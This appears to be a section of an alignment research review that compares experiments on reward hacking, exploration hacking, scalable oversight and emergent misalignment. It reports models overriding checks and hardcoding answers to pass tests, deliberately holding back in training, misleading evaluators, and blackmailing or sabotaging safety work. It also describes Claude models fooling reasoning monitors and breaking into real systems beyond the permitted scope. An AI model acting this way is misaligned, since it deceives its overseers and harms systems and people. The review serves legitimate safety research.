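*Countdown-Code* shows how much a conclusion can depend on which model is trained. The models first imitated solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated, and were then trained on a check they could alter. Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training. Two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters stayed below 20%, so a study of those alone would have found only a minor problem. Size wasn't the only factor, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama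 model hardly cheated, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to cheat without the imitation stage.

A capable agent might also avoid its best answers so that training won't change its behaviour, which AISI calls exploration hacking. In an experiment with weak rewards, this would look like a failure to learn. AISI suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate what a search should have found. It also proposes training agents to hold back on purpose, to test whether researchers' methods detect it.

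### Human errors

Faults that an experimenter writes into a verifier may be very different from the mistakes people make. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way to study human supervision called sandwiching, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The researcher picks a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a medical text.

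This puts the participants in roughly the position everyone will be in with more capable models, except that experts can tell whether they succeeded. The aim is a method reliable enough that the participants succeed on their first attempt, before the experts correct anything.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the experiment by using multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of expert judges, and by letting participants chat with a model but not train it. The two tasks were answering specialised exam questions and answering questions about stories of some 5,000 words within five minutes. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

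These figures come from 100 questions and four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well unaided (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others). That fits the design, which needs participants who know less than the model, but it reduces an already small sample. Nobody trained a model on the participants' judgements, so the model had no chance to learn their weaknesses.

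Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models that became more convincing to hurried evaluators without becoming more accurate. They used three rewards. Two were reward models for questions about long passages, one built from people's judgements of such answers and the other from general chat preferences. The third, for programming, was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

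| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of passage answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each passage question had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the model to mislead people.

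The time limits applied only to the people judging the finished models, not to the judgements behind the first reward in the table. The study therefore shows that training on stand-ins for human judgement can make people's errors worse, but it does not measure what happens when hurried people supply the rewards themselves.

A fuller experiment would combine the two designs. Non-experts would supply rewards under a time limit, an agent would train on those rewards, and experts with plenty of time would judge its work. Some comparison runs would use rewards from non-experts helped by an AI assistant, and others would use rewards from the experts.

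Persuasive reasoning can mislead AI supervisors too. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises they had been told were simulations. It then tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. The monitors would have missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as not real.

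### Conduct elsewhere

Training a model on an exploitable reward can teach it to cheat on other tasks too. *Countdown-Code* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles with reinforcement learning, then gave it ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests. Of its solutions that passed those tests, 38% did so by cheating, up from 3% before any training. The model had cheated on the puzzles by overriding the checking program, but on the new problems it cheated by copying expected answers into the code.

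MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much wider effect in 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained Claude models on programming tasks with known loopholes. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

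The most reliable remedy found was to change the training instructions to tell the model that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. The usual explanation is that models learn from their pretraining text that cheating goes with being untrustworthy. On this account, training a model that cheats against instructions strengthens an untrustworthy character in general, while training one that cheats with permission strengthens little more than doing what was asked.

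Two replications in 2026 came to different conclusions about permission to cheat as a remedy. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. They then measured ten kinds of misconduct, such as using blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system, or framing a colleague to expand the model's own role. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misconduct, clearly above models that had not. With permission to cheat, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

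AISI's replication used four open models from two families. The models learned to cheat reliably but misbehaved elsewhere only inconsistently. One 7-billion-parameter model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, while a repeat with a different seed did so in 39%. Most other kinds of misconduct stayed rare. Permission to cheat gave no clear benefit, and in two of the tests misconduct was highest with changed instructions. However, the team ran each version of the instructions only once, on one model, with a KL penalty that it later suspected had reduced misconduct in general. Jose and Stastny ran each condition five times, so their result on the remedy is more convincing, though it also covers only one model.

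AISI also had to repair the tests because the original graders sometimes counted confused or garbled answers from smaller models as misconduct. Training with a weak reward can also leave a model confused, and a poorly designed grader could easily count that loss of ability as evidence of bad intent.

Permission may also hide the problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning. Models trained with permission looked fine on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the training instructions, sometimes even when the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the models trained on answers they had written themselves, or on examples that included reasoning. Both kinds of training are closer to reinforcement learning, where the risk may therefore be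 smaller.

Mixing harmless examples into the training data can hide misalignment from standard tests. When 20% of the data was insecure code and the rest was harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. Tests of a model's behavior outside the training task should therefore include some prompts that look like that task. They also need a comparison model trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, because training can change a model's behavior even when it doesn't cheat.

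### Scoring three studies

| Claim | *When Self-Belief Misleads* | Egashira and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the task | Yes, on maths and logic | Depends on the error | Depends on the model's preparation |
| Uses a cheap signal as evidence | Not tested | Weak evidence against | Not tested |
| Behaves equally well unchecked | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
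| Holds as agents outgrow supervisors | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Holds with human errors | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Does no harm elsewhere | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The studies were designed to examine how training behaves, so the blank rows aren't a fault in them. The blank rows matter only if someone cites the studies to support a broader claim.

In CARE, the method in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, separate classifiers decide which majority votes to trust and which to discard. The agent only trains on the resulting rewards, so the study doesn't show an agent judging how far to trust easily obtained evidence. The study also has no random-reward run, which makes it slightly less certain that any improvement comes from the information in the rewards.

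The counterevidence in the middle column is weak because the faulty verifier's verdicts served as rewards on most training steps. Rahman and colleagues did test their models on other subjects and found that training on maths improved some science scores, but this is evidence about ability rather than conduct.

### Whether the lower claims are worth testing

One argument for such experiments is that the larger claims depend on the smaller ones. An agent that can't learn a task from rare rewards won't be much use under careful but expensive supervision, however honest it is. The experiments are also cheap enough to repeat, and they can overturn reassuring conclusions. For example, rewarding a single word in an arithmetic task showed that a faulty verifier can do more than slow training, though earlier work with random errors had suggested otherwise.

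The case against is that good laboratory results have repeatedly failed to carry over. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had scored 99.3% (chance is 50%) at catching flawed code from a model built to write it. The detector did little better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

Jose and Stastny found something similar when they tried to give models permission to reward hack in advance, by training them on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then passed every test of whether they believed this, approving of reward hacking when asked directly, in debates, and when judging their own cheating. Yet after learning to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, higher than every model not trained on the documents.

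Anthropic's incidents are the most serious example. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. When it later built one, the same model took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. Anthropic describes it as an open research problem to build tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use.

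All three examples concern reassuring results. A failure in a simple experiment is usually more informative, because it shows that the problem can occur even when the experimenter knows every fault in the reward. The problem may not occur elsewhere, as the Llama model that hardly cheated shows, but the failure gives developers something specific to look for. A success mostly rules out the faults that the experimenter thought to include.

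Many existing experiments could also provide more evidence about alignment with modest extra work. For example, a maths study with a hidden answer key already has the true reward for every episode. Researchers could therefore add a line about checking to randomly chosen prompts, or let the model edit its own test results, with some new runs but no new labels.
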